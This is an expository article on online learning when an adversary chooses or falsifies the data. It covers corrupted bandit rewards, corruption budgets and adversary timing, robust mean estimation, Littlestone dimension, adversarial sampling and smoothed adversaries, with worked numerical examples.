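# Learning from Rewards and Observations Chosen by an Adversary over Time

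## What does it mean for an adversary to choose a learner's data over time?

Online learning is the branch of machine learning that studies long series of decisions. An algorithm, called the learner, acts, observes something of the result, updates, and acts again. Much of the classical theory assumes that the observations come from a fixed probability distribution, like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Other theory lets an adversary choose or falsify the observations while watching what the learner does. The adversary may represent a real person with something to gain. It may also represent any process without a fixed distribution, because a guarantee that holds against a malicious opponent also holds against bad luck.

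Most of the results are theorems that bound how much a learner can lose against any adversary of a certain kind. The definitions matter because small differences in what the adversary may alter, or in when it must commit to its choices, can change a bound by a large factor.

### One round

An online shop might have ten products and room to show one of them on its front page. An algorithm picks which product to show each visitor. A click counts as 1 and no click as 0, but some of the clicks are fake. The algorithm receives no data on whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different product.

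This is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing K machines sees only the payout of the machine they just played. The K actions are called arms, and each visitor is one of T rounds. Each round proceeds as follows.

1. Chance, or the adversary, sets a clean reward between 0 and 1 for every product: what showing it to this visitor would really earn.
2. The learner gives each product a probability and draws one.
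3. The drawn product earns its clean reward.
4. The learner sees an observed reward, which equals the clean one unless the adversary has changed it.
5. The learner updates its probabilities for the next visitor.

The adversary may choose the change in step 4 before or after the draw in step 2. In problems where actions also lead to new states, the adversary may also falsify the state.

Tampering can lower a learner's observed rewards as well as raise them. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, describe a bot that repeatedly makes searches that trigger a certain advertisement but never clicks on it. This makes the advertisement look unpopular, so the learner shows a competitor's instead.

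### Regret

How many clicks should a good learner collect? There is no absolute answer, because a shop with dull products will get few clicks whatever it does. The usual yardstick is therefore relative. Write rₜ(a) for the clean reward of arm a in round t, and aₜ for the arm the learner chose. Then

regret = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ),

the total of the best single arm, picked with hindsight, minus the learner's own total.

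A learner can have low regret and still earn little reward. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, imagine a rigged casino whose owner sets every machine's payout in every round. If the owner set all of them to zero, every gambler would have zero regret. They also point out that regret is ambiguous when the owner reacts to the gambler. The regret formula uses the payouts that occurred, but a gambler who had stuck to one machine might have faced different ones. Policy regret compares against those other payouts.

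When rewards are random with fixed means, pseudo-regret is often more convenient than regret. It compares the learner with the arm that has the highest mean reward, whereas regret uses the arm that happened to do best. The gap Δ(a) of an arm a is the highest mean reward minus the mean reward of a. Pseudo-regret is the sum, over all arms, of Δ(a) times the expected number of rounds in which the learner plays a.

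Regret and pseudo-regret can differ substantially. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) has an example in which every arm is a fair coin, so all gaps are zero and every learner has zero pseudo-regret. With ten such arms and 10,000 rounds, each arm's total has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50, and the highest of the ten totals is on average about 77 above that mean. Every learner therefore has an expected regret of about 77. This chance excess grows like √T, which is why bounds that grow only like log T are often stated for pseudo-regret. Regret itself can also stay logarithmic when one arm is clearly the best, because chance then hardly ever changes which arm has the highest total. Lykouris and colleagues prove bounds of this kind.

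The usual goal is regret that is sublinear in T. A regret of 1,000 clicks after 100,000 visitors is one lost click per hundred visitors. If regret grows like √T, it reaches 10,000 clicks after ten million visitors, or one per thousand, and the loss per visitor keeps shrinking towards zero. With linear regret, the loss per visitor never shrinks. Against an adversary, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi ask for sublinear regret under every possible assignment of rewards, so that the guarantee does not depend on guessing what the adversary will do.

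### Two algorithms for random rewards

Many attacks and defences start from the two standard algorithms for honest, random rewards. Both keep an average of the rewards seen from each arm and a margin of error around it. In Aleksandrs Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the margin after n plays of an arm is √(2 log T / n), with the natural logarithm. For any one arm and number of plays, the true mean falls outside this margin with probability at most 2/T⁴.

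The upper confidence bound algorithm, UCB, adds the margin to the average and plays the arm with the largest sum. With 100,000 visitors, log T is about 11.5. A product shown 100 times with 30 clicks then has a margin of 0.48 and a score of 0.78, while a product shown 2,500 times with a click rate of 40% has a margin of 0.10 and a score of 0.50. UCB shows the first product because so little is known about it. If the algorithm plays a bad arm, that arm's score must be at least the best arm's score, which is at least the best arm's true mean. The bad arm's score exceeds its own true mean by at most two margins, so its gap is at most two margins. Solving for the number of plays shows that an arm with gap Δ is played at most about 8 log T/Δ² times. Each play loses Δ in expected reward, so the arm adds at most about 8 log T/Δ to the pseudo-regret. For a gap of 0.1, these bounds are about 9,200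 displays and 920 lost clicks.

Arm elimination plays all remaining arms in rotation and compares their intervals, each of which is the arm's average reward plus or minus a margin. Once an arm's interval lies entirely below another's, the algorithm drops that arm permanently, and eventually only one arm remains. As long as the intervals of a bad arm and the best arm overlap, the gap Δ between their mean rewards is at most four margins, so the same reasoning gives a bound of the same order, log T/Δ per arm, with a larger constant. If misleading early rewards cause the algorithm to drop the best arm, it never plays that arm again.

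These constants come from simple proofs and are larger than necessary. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that later work reduced the leading term for UCB to almost log T/(2Δ), or about 58 clicks in the example above, and that a lower bound rules out a better constant in general.

A bound with Δ in the denominator is useless when two arms are nearly equal, but confusing such arms adds little regret. Arms with a gap below some threshold ε add at most εT in total, and the others add at most order K log T/ε. Choosing ε to balance the two gives a regret of order √(KT log T), whatever the gaps. A later variant of UCB called MOSS removed the logarithm, and the resulting √(KT) matches, up to a constant, a lower bound that holds for every algorithm. With ten products and 100,000 visitors, √(KT) is 1,000 clicks. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) note in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial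 Corruptions* that the hard case behind the lower bound has gaps of about √(K/T), which is 0.01 here. The learner can hardly detect such a gap in the time available, and loses 1,000 clicks if it doesn't. Both rates are still the targets. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) uses them as its two standards of optimality and works out the regret of UCB more exactly.

In Slivkins's analysis, a learner that explores on a fixed schedule, regardless of what it has seen, has regret of order T^(2/3). UCB and elimination have lower regret because they use early observations to choose which actions to try next. Anyone who can falsify those observations can therefore influence the learner's later choices.

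### Real rewards and reported rewards

An adversary can change the shop's clean rewards or only the learner's record of them. A competitor who undercuts the shop's price for kettles makes them less attractive, so they really earn fewer clicks, and the learner observes these lower rewards accurately. A competitor who hires a botnet leaves the clean rewards unchanged but makes the learner's record of them false.

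Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, study an adversary that both chooses the rewards and falsifies what the learner observes. In a linear bandit, d numbers describe each arm, and the reward before falsification is a weighted sum of them. The adversary sets new weights every round, then alters the reward the learner sees, subject to a total budget C. The problem becomes an ordinary one with adversarial rewards if nothing is falsified, and a random-reward problem with falsified observations if the weights stay fixed.

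Di and Gu give two reasons why the second power adds something for an adversary that already sets the rewards. First, the false number depends on the arm the learner drew, so no weights chosen beforehand can reproduce it. Second, regret is measured on the clean rewards, whatever the learner saw. The first reason depends on linear structure. As Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) explain in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, changing the weights shifts the arms' rewards together, in a linear way, while a falsification can follow any pattern. In the plain bandit problem, nothing links the arms, so only the second reason remains. One can run an algorithm built for adversarial rewards and treat the false numbers as real, but its guarantee will then apply only to the false numbers.

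To see how far apart the two kinds of regret can be, suppose the shop has a kettle that would really earn a click in each of three rounds and a lamp that would earn none. In the first two rounds, someone adds a fake click to the lamp's record.

| Round | Kettle, clean and observed | Lamp, clean | Lamp, observed | Product shown | Really earned | Seen by the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | lamp | 0 | 1 |
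| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | lamp | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | kettle | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 0 | 2 | | 1 | 3 |

On the observed numbers, the learner has 3 clicks, as many as the best product, so its regret is 0. On the clean numbers, it has 1 click and the kettle has 3, so its regret is 2. The total tampering, C, is also 2, so the two regrets differ by exactly C. In general, a unit of tampering can change both the learner's total and the benchmark's total by one, so the regrets differ by at most 2C, provided C counts changes to all the arms.

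A larger example from Gupta and colleagues shows that observed regret can be low even when the learner's real loss is large. One arm always pays 1 and the other always 0, and in each round the adversary swaps the two numbers with probability one half. The learner sees pure noise and can only guess. Over 1,000 rounds its true earnings are about 500, while the good arm would have earned 1,000, and C is also about 500. Its observed regret is still around zero, because it falls about 250 behind the good arm in the 500 or so unswapped rounds and gains about 250 on it in the swapped rounds, where the good arm appears to pay 0. Algorithms designed for adversarial rewards, such as Exp3, meet their √T regret bound here only because of this cancellation.

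Whether regret should count the observed rewards or the clean ones depends on which the learner actually receives. If fake clicks bring in real money, regret on the observed rewards may be the right measure. For click fraud, fake reviews and spam, Gupta and colleagues argue that regret should count the clean rewards, and most later work follows them. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) applies the same rule to problems with full feedback, where the learner sees a loss for every action. The learner suffers the clean loss but sees only the corrupted one. Older theorems need checking, though, because the convention varies. Lykouris and colleagues count the corrupted reward in their main result and treat the clean version as a variant. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses clean rewards and mentions the other convention as an alternative.

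### What the adversary knows when it acts

Adversaries also differ in how much they have seen by the time they must choose.

An oblivious adversary chooses all the rewards and observations before the first round, so it cannot react to what the learner does. It may know the learner's program, but it cannot know how the learner's random draws will turn out.

An adaptive adversary chooses each round's data after seeing all earlier rounds. If it must decide how to tamper with the data before the learner draws an arm, the tampering is called weak corruption. In the protocol of Lykouris and colleagues, such an adversary first sees the round's clean reward for every arm and the probability that the learner will draw each one, but not which arm the learner will draw.

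With strong corruption, the adversary acts after seeing which arm the learner pulled. In the protocol of *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), it also sees the arm's clean reward before deciding what reward the learner will see. A botnet that reacts to the product on display is an example of this kind of adversary.

All these distinctions matter only if the learner randomises. As Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note, an adversary that knows a deterministic learner's program can simulate the whole game in advance, so it gains nothing by reacting to the learner's choices. It also gains nothing by waiting for a random draw, since there is none. For linear bandits with random rewards, Liu and colleagues proved that no deterministic algorithm can take advantage of corruption being weak, whereas a randomised one can, which reduces the regret caused by each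 unit of corruption by a factor of about √d. UCB and arm elimination are deterministic once their tie-breaking rules are fixed.

### Two ways to count the tampering

Write yₜ(a) for the number the learner would see if it played arm a in round t. The corruption budget C then has two common definitions:

weak: C = Σₜ maxₐ |yₜ(a) − rₜ(a)|

strong: C = Σₜ |yₜ(aₜ) − rₜ(aₜ)|

Under the weak budget, the adversary's largest change to any arm counts each round, even if the learner played another arm. Under the strong budget, only the change to the arm the learner chose counts, so the total is never larger than under the weak budget.

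An adversary that sees the learner's choice can need a far smaller budget than one that must commit beforehand. Suppose 60% of visitors would click on the kettle and 50% on the lamp, but the adversary erases every click on the kettle. The learner soon favors the lamp and shows the kettle to only 1,000 of 100,000 visitors. An adversary that sees which product is on display erases about 600 clicks, which is the strong budget. One that must commit beforehand has to erase the kettle's clicks in every round, even when the lamp is shown, so its budget is about 60,000. The shop's pseudo-regret is 9,900 clicks in both cases. Because this is more than sixteen times the strong budget, the rule that clean and observed regret lie within 2C of each other fails when C is the strong budget. Wang and colleagues use an attack of this sort to argue that the two models are fundamentally different despite their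 similar formulas.

Liu and colleagues show that the timing of an adversary's choice and the accounting of its budget are two descriptions of the same thing. An adversary that waits for the draw could instead decide beforehand what it will do for each arm, then follow the plan for the arm that comes up. We can therefore treat every adversary as committing before the draw and express its strength through the budget formula alone.

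Other formulas are also used, and they can give very different values for the same act. If the adversary makes a single change of size 1 to the chosen arm in 10,000 rounds, both budgets above equal 1. A measure based on squared changes, which Liu and colleagues list in their survey of earlier work, equals 100, and one that multiplies the largest change by the number of rounds equals 10,000. Because these formulas define C differently, a bound that looks worse in terms of C may be the better one. It also matters whether the learner knows C in advance, as Di and Gu assume, or does not, as in the main result of Gupta and colleagues.

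The names are a trap too. Wang and colleagues borrow theirs from an older literature on online algorithms, in which "weak" means oblivious.

| What the adversary knows when it tampers | Name in Di and Gu | Name in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing of the learner's draws | oblivious | weak |
| Earlier rounds, but not the current arm | weak | medium, or "corruption" |
| Earlier rounds and the current arm | strong | strong, or "attack" |

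A "weak adversary" in a theorem may therefore be one that never reacts, or one that reacts to everything except the current draw. The order of steps in the paper's protocol shows more reliably than the label which kind the theorem covers.

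## What is lost when the data stop being a fixed dataset?

In the simplest theory of falsified data, a statistician collects a dataset, an adversary alters part of it once, and the statistician computes an estimate from the result. The guarantees are strong, but they depend on the unaltered data still being representative. If the adversary can instead choose each item after seeing what happened with the earlier ones, there may be no representative data to rely on.

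### Altering a fraction of a dataset

*Online Robust Mean Estimation* (Kane, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) defines the strong contamination model as one in which the adversary inspects the whole sample and then replaces up to a fraction η of it with arbitrary values. Suppose the sample comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and η is 5%. The average is then useless as an estimate of the mean, because one huge value can move it anywhere. The median is much safer. The adversary can raise it most by moving the lowest 5% of the observations far above the rest. The new median is then the 55th percentile of the clean sample, about 0.13 above the true mean. Collecting more data does not remove this error, but the adversary cannot make it larger.

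Data with many coordinates are harder to protect. If the altered points are far out in every coordinate, each coordinate's median is off by about 0.07, and with 10,000 coordinates the medians together are about 6.6 from the true mean. For many years the alternative was a method whose running time grew exponentially with the number of coordinates. According to *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025), two papers overcame this limitation around 2016.

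The newer algorithms detect falsified points by their effect on the variance. To shift the average by 0.5 in some direction, 5% of the points must lie about 10 units away from the rest. Those points add about 5 to the variance in that direction, where honest data have a variance of 1. An algorithm can therefore find the direction with the most variance, discard the most extreme points along it, and repeat until no direction looks unusual. Any falsified points that remain can move the average only slightly.

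This works only if the honest data are stable, meaning that their mean and variance stay close to the true values whichever small fraction of the points one removes. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes how every known algorithm of this kind relies on this condition. In the normal example, removing the top 5% lowers the mean of the rest by about 0.11. With enough data, the algorithms' error for such distributions is of order η√log(1/η), regardless of the number of coordinates. For normal data with m coordinates and N observations, the best possible error is of order η + √(m/N) (*High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*, 2018).

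Letting the adversary see the sample before altering it makes surprisingly little difference. Suppose an algorithm withstands an adversary who must commit to its changes before the sample is drawn. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that the algorithm also withstands an adversary who sees the sample first, provided the statistician collects a larger sample and runs the algorithm on a random part of it. An algorithm that used n observations may need a sample of order n⁴, with further factors that depend on the required accuracy and the number of changes open to the adversary. Some increase is unavoidable in general, because one testing problem needs n observations against the first adversary and about n^(4/3) against the second, or roughly 10,000 instead of 1,000.

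Even releasing the data in instalments does limited damage. In the problem that Kane and colleagues study, some of the sensors are malicious, and the statistician must publish an estimate after each of T rounds of readings. If every round were treated as a separate problem, the same malicious sensors could distort each estimate, and the total error could grow like √T, which is about 32 for 1,000 rounds. Their algorithm sets how much it relies on each sensor from that sensor's record, which limits the growth to order log T, or about 7. This is possible because the honest sensors report the same readings whatever the statistician publishes.

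### Questions chosen in the light of earlier answers

Now suppose a learner must predict whether a customer will accept a quoted price. It sees the answer after each prediction, so it gets more information than a bandit learner. The adversary picks every price and every answer. Its only restriction is that the answers must fit a customer who accepts any price up to some fixed limit and refuses anything higher.

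Prices are whole numbers from 1 to 1,023, so the customer's limit has 1,024 possible values, including zero. The adversary quotes 512 and has the customer give the opposite of the answer the learner predicts. If the customer says no, the limits from 0 to 511 remain possible; if the customer says yes, those from 512 to 1,023 do. The adversary then repeats this with the midpoint of the remaining limits, and each round adds a mistake and halves the number of possible limits. After ten rounds, the learner has made ten mistakes and one limit remains. The best fixed rule uses that limit and makes no mistakes, so the regret is 10.

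The learner can also guarantee that it makes at most ten mistakes by predicting whatever most of the remaining limits imply, because each mistake then eliminates at least half of them.

If prices can be any real number, the adversary can always choose another midpoint and never has to stop. Predicting at random at best halves the number of mistakes, because the adversary can decide each answer with a fair coin, which makes any prediction wrong half the time. It could even toss all the coins before the first round, without seeing any predictions. The learner keeps making mistakes because the adversary chooses each price based on the earlier answers.

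Robust statistics does not help here. Every answer is true of the customer the adversary ends up with, so there are no outliers to discard, and no uncorrupted 95% of the data would have been the same under another adversary.

With independent random prices, the same problem is easy. A learner can predict a yes only up to the highest price it has seen accepted. In round t it errs only if the new price is the highest accepted one so far, which has a probability of at most 1/t. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most about 7.5 in 1,000 rounds and 14 in a million, even when prices are real numbers. (Partly random prices lie between these two extremes.)

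### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

Learning theory uses two numbers to measure the difference between these problems. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points on which the rules in a class can produce every pattern of yes and no. The price rules can give either answer for a single price. For two prices, no rule gives yes for the higher and no for the lower, so the VC dimension is 1.

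A class is learnable from independent data exactly when its VC dimension is finite (see Dogariu and Yu, 2023, *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning*).

The Littlestone dimension replaces the set of points with a tree. The root holds the first point, and two branches, one for each answer, lead to the next points. For every path down the tree, some rule in the class must fit all the answers along it. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that meets this condition. The midpoint strategy follows such a tree, with 512 at the root, 256 and 768 below it, and ten levels. No such tree can be deeper, because a tree of depth d has 2^d paths and each path needs a different rule.

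A shattered set of points is a special case of a shattered tree in which every node on a level holds the same point, so the VC dimension is never larger than the Littlestone dimension.

| Class of rules | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Yes up to a limit, 1,023 possible prices | 1 | 10 |
| Yes up to a limit, any real price | 1 | infinite |
| Yes at exactly one price, any real price | 1 | 1 |

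When some rule in the class fits every answer, the Littlestone dimension d is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on any deterministic learner. The adversary forces d mistakes by walking down the tree. The learner can avoid making more than d by always predicting the answer that would leave the set of rules with the larger Littlestone dimension. The two possible sets of remaining rules cannot both have dimension d, since joining their trees under the current point would give a tree of depth d + 1. Each wrong prediction therefore lowers the dimension by at least one.

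The last row of the table shows that an infinite class can be easy. The learner predicts no until it is wrong once, and then it knows the one acceptable price. But the most natural method of learning, choosing a rule that best fits the past, fails on this class. It works for every learnable class when the data are independent, though not for every one online, as *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (2020) points out. A learner that always adopts a rule from the class must name some acceptable price. If the adversary can foresee which one, it quotes that price and answers no in every round. The learner is then wrong every time, while infinitely many rules have made no mistakes.

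### Random samples of a stream that reacts

*The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) studies whether a random sample still represents the data when an adversary chooses the data in response to the sampling. In each of n rounds of a game, the adversary submits an item, the sampler keeps it with some fixed probability, and the adversary sees whether it was kept. The final sample should roughly match the full data on the share of items in every set of some class, such as the share below each possible value.

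The midpoint strategy works here too. The adversary starts with the range from 0 to 1 and always submits the middle of its current range. It moves to the upper half if the sampler keeps the item and to the lower half otherwise.

| Round | Range | Item submitted | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | no |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | yes |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | no |
| 4 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.3125 | yes |
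| 5 | 0.3125 to 0.375 | 0.34375 | no |

Each new item is larger than everything in the sample and smaller than everything the sampler rejected. The sample therefore always consists of the smallest items in the stream, here 0.25 and 0.3125. If the sampler keeps 1% of a long stream, its estimate of the median is the stream's 0.5th percentile.

Yet the sample is accurate for any single range fixed in advance. Suppose the sampler keeps each item with probability p and counts every kept item as 1/p items. When the adversary submits an item from the range, the estimated count rises by 1/p with probability p, so it rises by 1 on average, just like the true count. The adversary decides whether the item lies in the range, but it cannot influence the random choice of whether to keep it. The difference between the two counts is therefore a martingale, a random process whose expected next value always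 equals its current one, and such processes rarely drift far when their steps are small. The attack succeeds because the range on which the sample is most misleading, everything up to the largest kept item, depends on which items the sampler happened to keep.

A larger sample can cover all the ranges if there are finitely many. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that a sampler that keeps a fixed number of items can estimate the fraction of the stream in each of M ranges within ε, except with probability δ, if it keeps 2(ln M + ln(2/δ))/ε² items. For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, about 740 items are enough for a single range and about 2,100 for the 1,024 ranges of the price example. If the items are 64-bit numbers, about 9,600 are enough for every cut-off value, however long the stream is.

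The attack is mostly a theoretical threat to ordinary numerical data, because running the midpoint version for 1,000 rounds requires numbers about 300 digits long. An improved version, which divides the range unevenly because the sampler keeps few items, still requires about 125 digits. But counting the sets gives no guarantee for an infinite class, even one as simple as the last in the earlier table.

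### When sampling and prediction are possible

The Littlestone dimension closes this gap. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, proved that the following are equivalent for any class of sets:

- The class satisfies an adversarial uniform law of large numbers. That is, for any error ε and failure probability δ, there is a sample size that works for all the sets at once, against any adversary and for streams of any length.
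- The class is online learnable, which means that some learner has sublinear regret against every adversary.
- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension d.

The paper obtains a sample size of O((d + log(1/δ))/ε²), which ordinary random sampling achieves. This has the same form as the classical result for independent data, with the Littlestone dimension d in place of the VC dimension. Some classes need a sample of order d/ε² whatever the sampler does. The paper leaves open whether every class needs a sample this large, although the required size must grow at least linearly with d. The monograph by Woodruff and Zhou (2026), *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, still treats the Littlestone dimension as the right measure for this problem.

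The same paper shows that the best possible regret for prediction is Θ(√(dT)), even when no rule fits all the answers. Earlier upper and lower bounds differed by a factor of √log T, which is about 3.4 for 100,000 rounds.

The price example, where d is 10, illustrates the lower bound. Over 100,000 rounds, the adversary shows the price at the top of the tree 10,000 times, choosing each answer by a fair coin flip. It then follows the branch for the more common answer and does the same with the next price, until it has used ten prices. Every learner is wrong half the time on average. Some fixed limit agrees with the more common answer at all ten prices, so on average it makes about 40 more correct predictions than the learner at each price, or about 400 in total. The formula √(dT) gives 1,000, which is the same order of magnitude.

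### How well a class can fit coin tosses

The proof of the upper bounds uses a quantity that Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, apply to online prediction, called sequential Rademacher complexity. It measures how well the rules in a class can match pure noise when the data may react to that noise. Let s₁, …, s_T be fair coin tosses worth +1 or −1, and let each rule g answer +1 or −1. The point zₜ may depend on the tosses before round t. Then

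R_T = max over strategies z of E[ max over g of (1/T) Σₜ sₜ g(zₜ) ].

The ordinary Rademacher complexity has the same formula but fixes all the points before the first toss. For the price rules and 1,000 fixed, distinct prices, it is about 0.05, because a single cut-off can match only a little of the noise, and it shrinks towards zero like 1/√T as the number of rounds T grows. If the prices can follow the midpoint strategy instead, some cut-off matches every toss, so the value is 1 for any number of rounds.

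Rakhlin and colleagues report that R_T controls how far averages can stray from their expected values, across all rules in a class at once, when each observation may depend on earlier ones. The averages are guaranteed to converge to their expected values across the whole class exactly when R_T goes to zero. R_T also bounds the best achievable regret per round from above and below, as *Online Learning of Pure States is as Hard as Mixed States* (2025) summarises.

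To connect this with sampling, Alon and colleagues compare the real sample of k items with an imaginary second sample of k items drawn from the other rounds. If the real sample misrepresents the stream, it will usually differ from the second sample too. They then tell the adversary which 2k rounds were sampled, but not which sample each round belongs to. This can only help the adversary, and it reduces a stream of any length to 2k items. Assigning those items to the two samples is almost the same as tossing a coin for each one, so sequential Rademacher complexity bounds the largest imbalance between the samples. For a class of Littlestone dimension d, the counts differ by order √(dk) and the shares by order √(d/k). Setting the difference in shares equal to ε gives a sample size of order d/ε².

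The difficult part was proving the √(dk) bound without an extra logarithm. For fixed data, mathematicians approximate a class by a small collection of representative sets. Nobody knew whether small enough collections exist when an adversary can adapt the data over time. Alon and colleagues instead draw a prediction procedure at random, from a distribution that gives it a reasonable chance of being close to any given set in the class.

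### Keeping the next coin toss hidden

These results hold even if the adversary knows the sampler's program and sees the whole sample after every round. Only the sampler's future coin tosses must stay hidden. *The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model* (Ajtai, Braverman and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this to a model in which the adversary sees an algorithm's full memory and all its past random bits, and the algorithm draws fresh bits each round.

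An algorithm that draws its random numbers once and reuses them is much easier to attack. One standard method for estimating the sum of squared item counts in a stream gives each possible item a random sign at the start, stores the signed total, and reports its square. This estimate is correct on average if the stream does not depend on the signs. Woodruff and Zhou describe how an adversary who sees only the estimates can add items one at a time and keep those that raise the estimate. With a single signed total and 10,000 possible items, the adversary ends up with about 5,000 items that all have the same sign, so the estimate is about 25 million when the true answer is about 5,000.

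Prediction needs fresh randomness too, unless some rule is guaranteed to fit every answer. A class with two rules, "always yes" and "always no", has a Littlestone dimension of 1. An adversary who knows each prediction before fixing the answer can make the learner wrong in all T rounds, while the better of the two rules is wrong in at most half of them, so the regret is at least T/2. The √(dT) guarantee requires the adversary to commit to each answer before the learner draws its prediction.

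A leaked random seed has the same effect on sampling. If a shop keeps 1% of its records, an adversary who knows in advance which ones it will keep can submit kettle sales in those rounds and lamp sales in all the others. The sample will then contain only kettle sales, although they make up 1% of the stream.

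## How much randomness in the data is enough to restore learning?

The midpoint strategy works because the adversary can set each price exactly where the learner is least certain. Two models limit this control. In the first, the adversary can choose each item only imprecisely. In the second, some items are drawn at random and the adversary chooses the rest, but the learner may decline to predict. In both models, a finite VC dimension is nearly enough to make a class learnable, even if its Littlestone dimension is infinite.

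### Adversaries with imprecise aim

In each round, a smoothed adversary chooses a probability distribution, and the item is drawn at random from it. The choice may depend on everything that has happened so far, but the distribution must not be too concentrated. It may make any set of items at most 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed distribution called the base measure, where σ is a number between 0 and 1. With σ = 1, all items are independent draws from the base measure, and as σ approaches zero the restriction disappears. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari proposed the model in *Online Learning* (2011), hoping that it would make classes with infinite Littlestone dimension tractable.

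Suppose prices are real numbers between 0 and 1, the base measure is uniform and σ is 0.01. The adversary can draw a price from any range of width 0.01, but not from a narrower one. It can roughly follow the midpoint strategy for six or seven rounds, until the customer's possible limits span less than 0.01. After that, many of its prices fall outside the range of possible limits. Once that range has shrunk to 0.0001, at most 1% of prices can fall inside it.

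Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, proved that a learner who knows the base measure can achieve a regret of order

√(Td ln(T/(dσ))) + d ln(T/(dσ)),

up to smaller factors, for any class of VC dimension d. The adversary may react to the learner and may choose the answers freely. For the price rules, where d is 1, and 100,000 rounds, the formula gives about 1,290 when σ is 0.01 and 1,460 when σ is 0.0001. Making the adversary's aim a hundred times finer raises the bound by only 14%.

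Earlier proofs covered oblivious adversaries, whose items are independent of one another. An adaptive adversary can make each item depend on the earlier ones, so the usual arguments don't apply. Haghtalab and colleagues handle this case with a coupling, which generates two random processes together so that they can be compared.

Suppose the adversary wants a uniform draw from some set S that has a probability of at least σ under the base measure. (Every distribution it may choose is a mixture of such draws.) The following procedure produces the same item in a roundabout way:

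1. Draw k points from the base measure, ignoring S.
2. If any of them lie in S, present one of those at random.
3. If none do, draw the item directly from S.

The item has exactly the distribution the adversary chose. It is also one of k points that the adversary had no influence on, unless all k points missed S, which happens with probability at most (1 − σ)^k. With σ = 0.01 and k = 2,000, the chance that this happens at least once in 100,000 rounds is at most about 0.02%. If it never happens, every item the adversary presents comes from a pool of 200 million independent draws.

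The learner prepares a finite list of rules in advance, such that every rule in the class has a stand-in on the list that disagrees with it on at most a fraction ε of the base measure. A list of (41/ε)^d rules is always enough. Standard algorithms for combining a finite number of rules then have regret of order √(Td ln(1/ε)) against the best rule on the list. The adversary could still choose items on which a good rule and its stand-in disagree. But the whole pool contains at least as many of these items as the adversary's selection does, and because the pool is independent, classical VC theory bounds their number for all rules at once. The learner keeps them rare by choosing ε to be roughly dσ/T. A smaller σ therefore requires a longer list, but the regret depends only on the logarithm of the list's length.

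Some dependence on σ is unavoidable. If σ is 1/1,023, the adversary can divide the prices into 1,023 equal bands and draw each price uniformly from any band it chooses. This recreates the game with 1,023 whole-number prices, so the regret is again at least of order √(10T). Haghtalab and colleagues extend this construction to a lower bound of order √(dT log(1/(dσ))) for some classes of VC dimension d.

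### Unknown base measures and limited computing time

A learner can prepare the list only if it knows the base measure. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) showed that without this knowledge the best possible regret is of order √(dT/σ), up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound applies even when some rule fits every answer. *On the Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization with Smoothed Data* (2024) had already shown that a logarithmic dependence on σ is impossible without knowing the base measure, and that choosing the rule that best fits the past gives sublinear regret if the answers match some rule in the class on average.

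Even with a known base measure, the list is usually far too long to use. For d = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the bound on its length is about 10⁹⁶ rules. In practice, programs search for a rule that fits a set of examples well, and theorists model this by counting each best-fit search as a single step. According to *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022), for some classes, an algorithm that relies on such searches and runs in time polynomial in T must have regret polynomial in 1/σ. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) gives such an algorithm for yes-or-no predictions, with regret of order √(dT/√σ).

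The table compares the bounds for d = 10 and a million rounds, leaving out constants and factors logarithmic in T.

| Base measure | Method | Order of regret | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Any | √(dT log(1/σ)) | 6,800 | 9,600 |
| Known | Best-fit searches | √(dT/√σ) | 10,000 | 32,000 |
| Unknown | Any | √(dT/σ) | 32,000 | 320,000 |
| Unknown | Best-fit searches | d√(T/σ) | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

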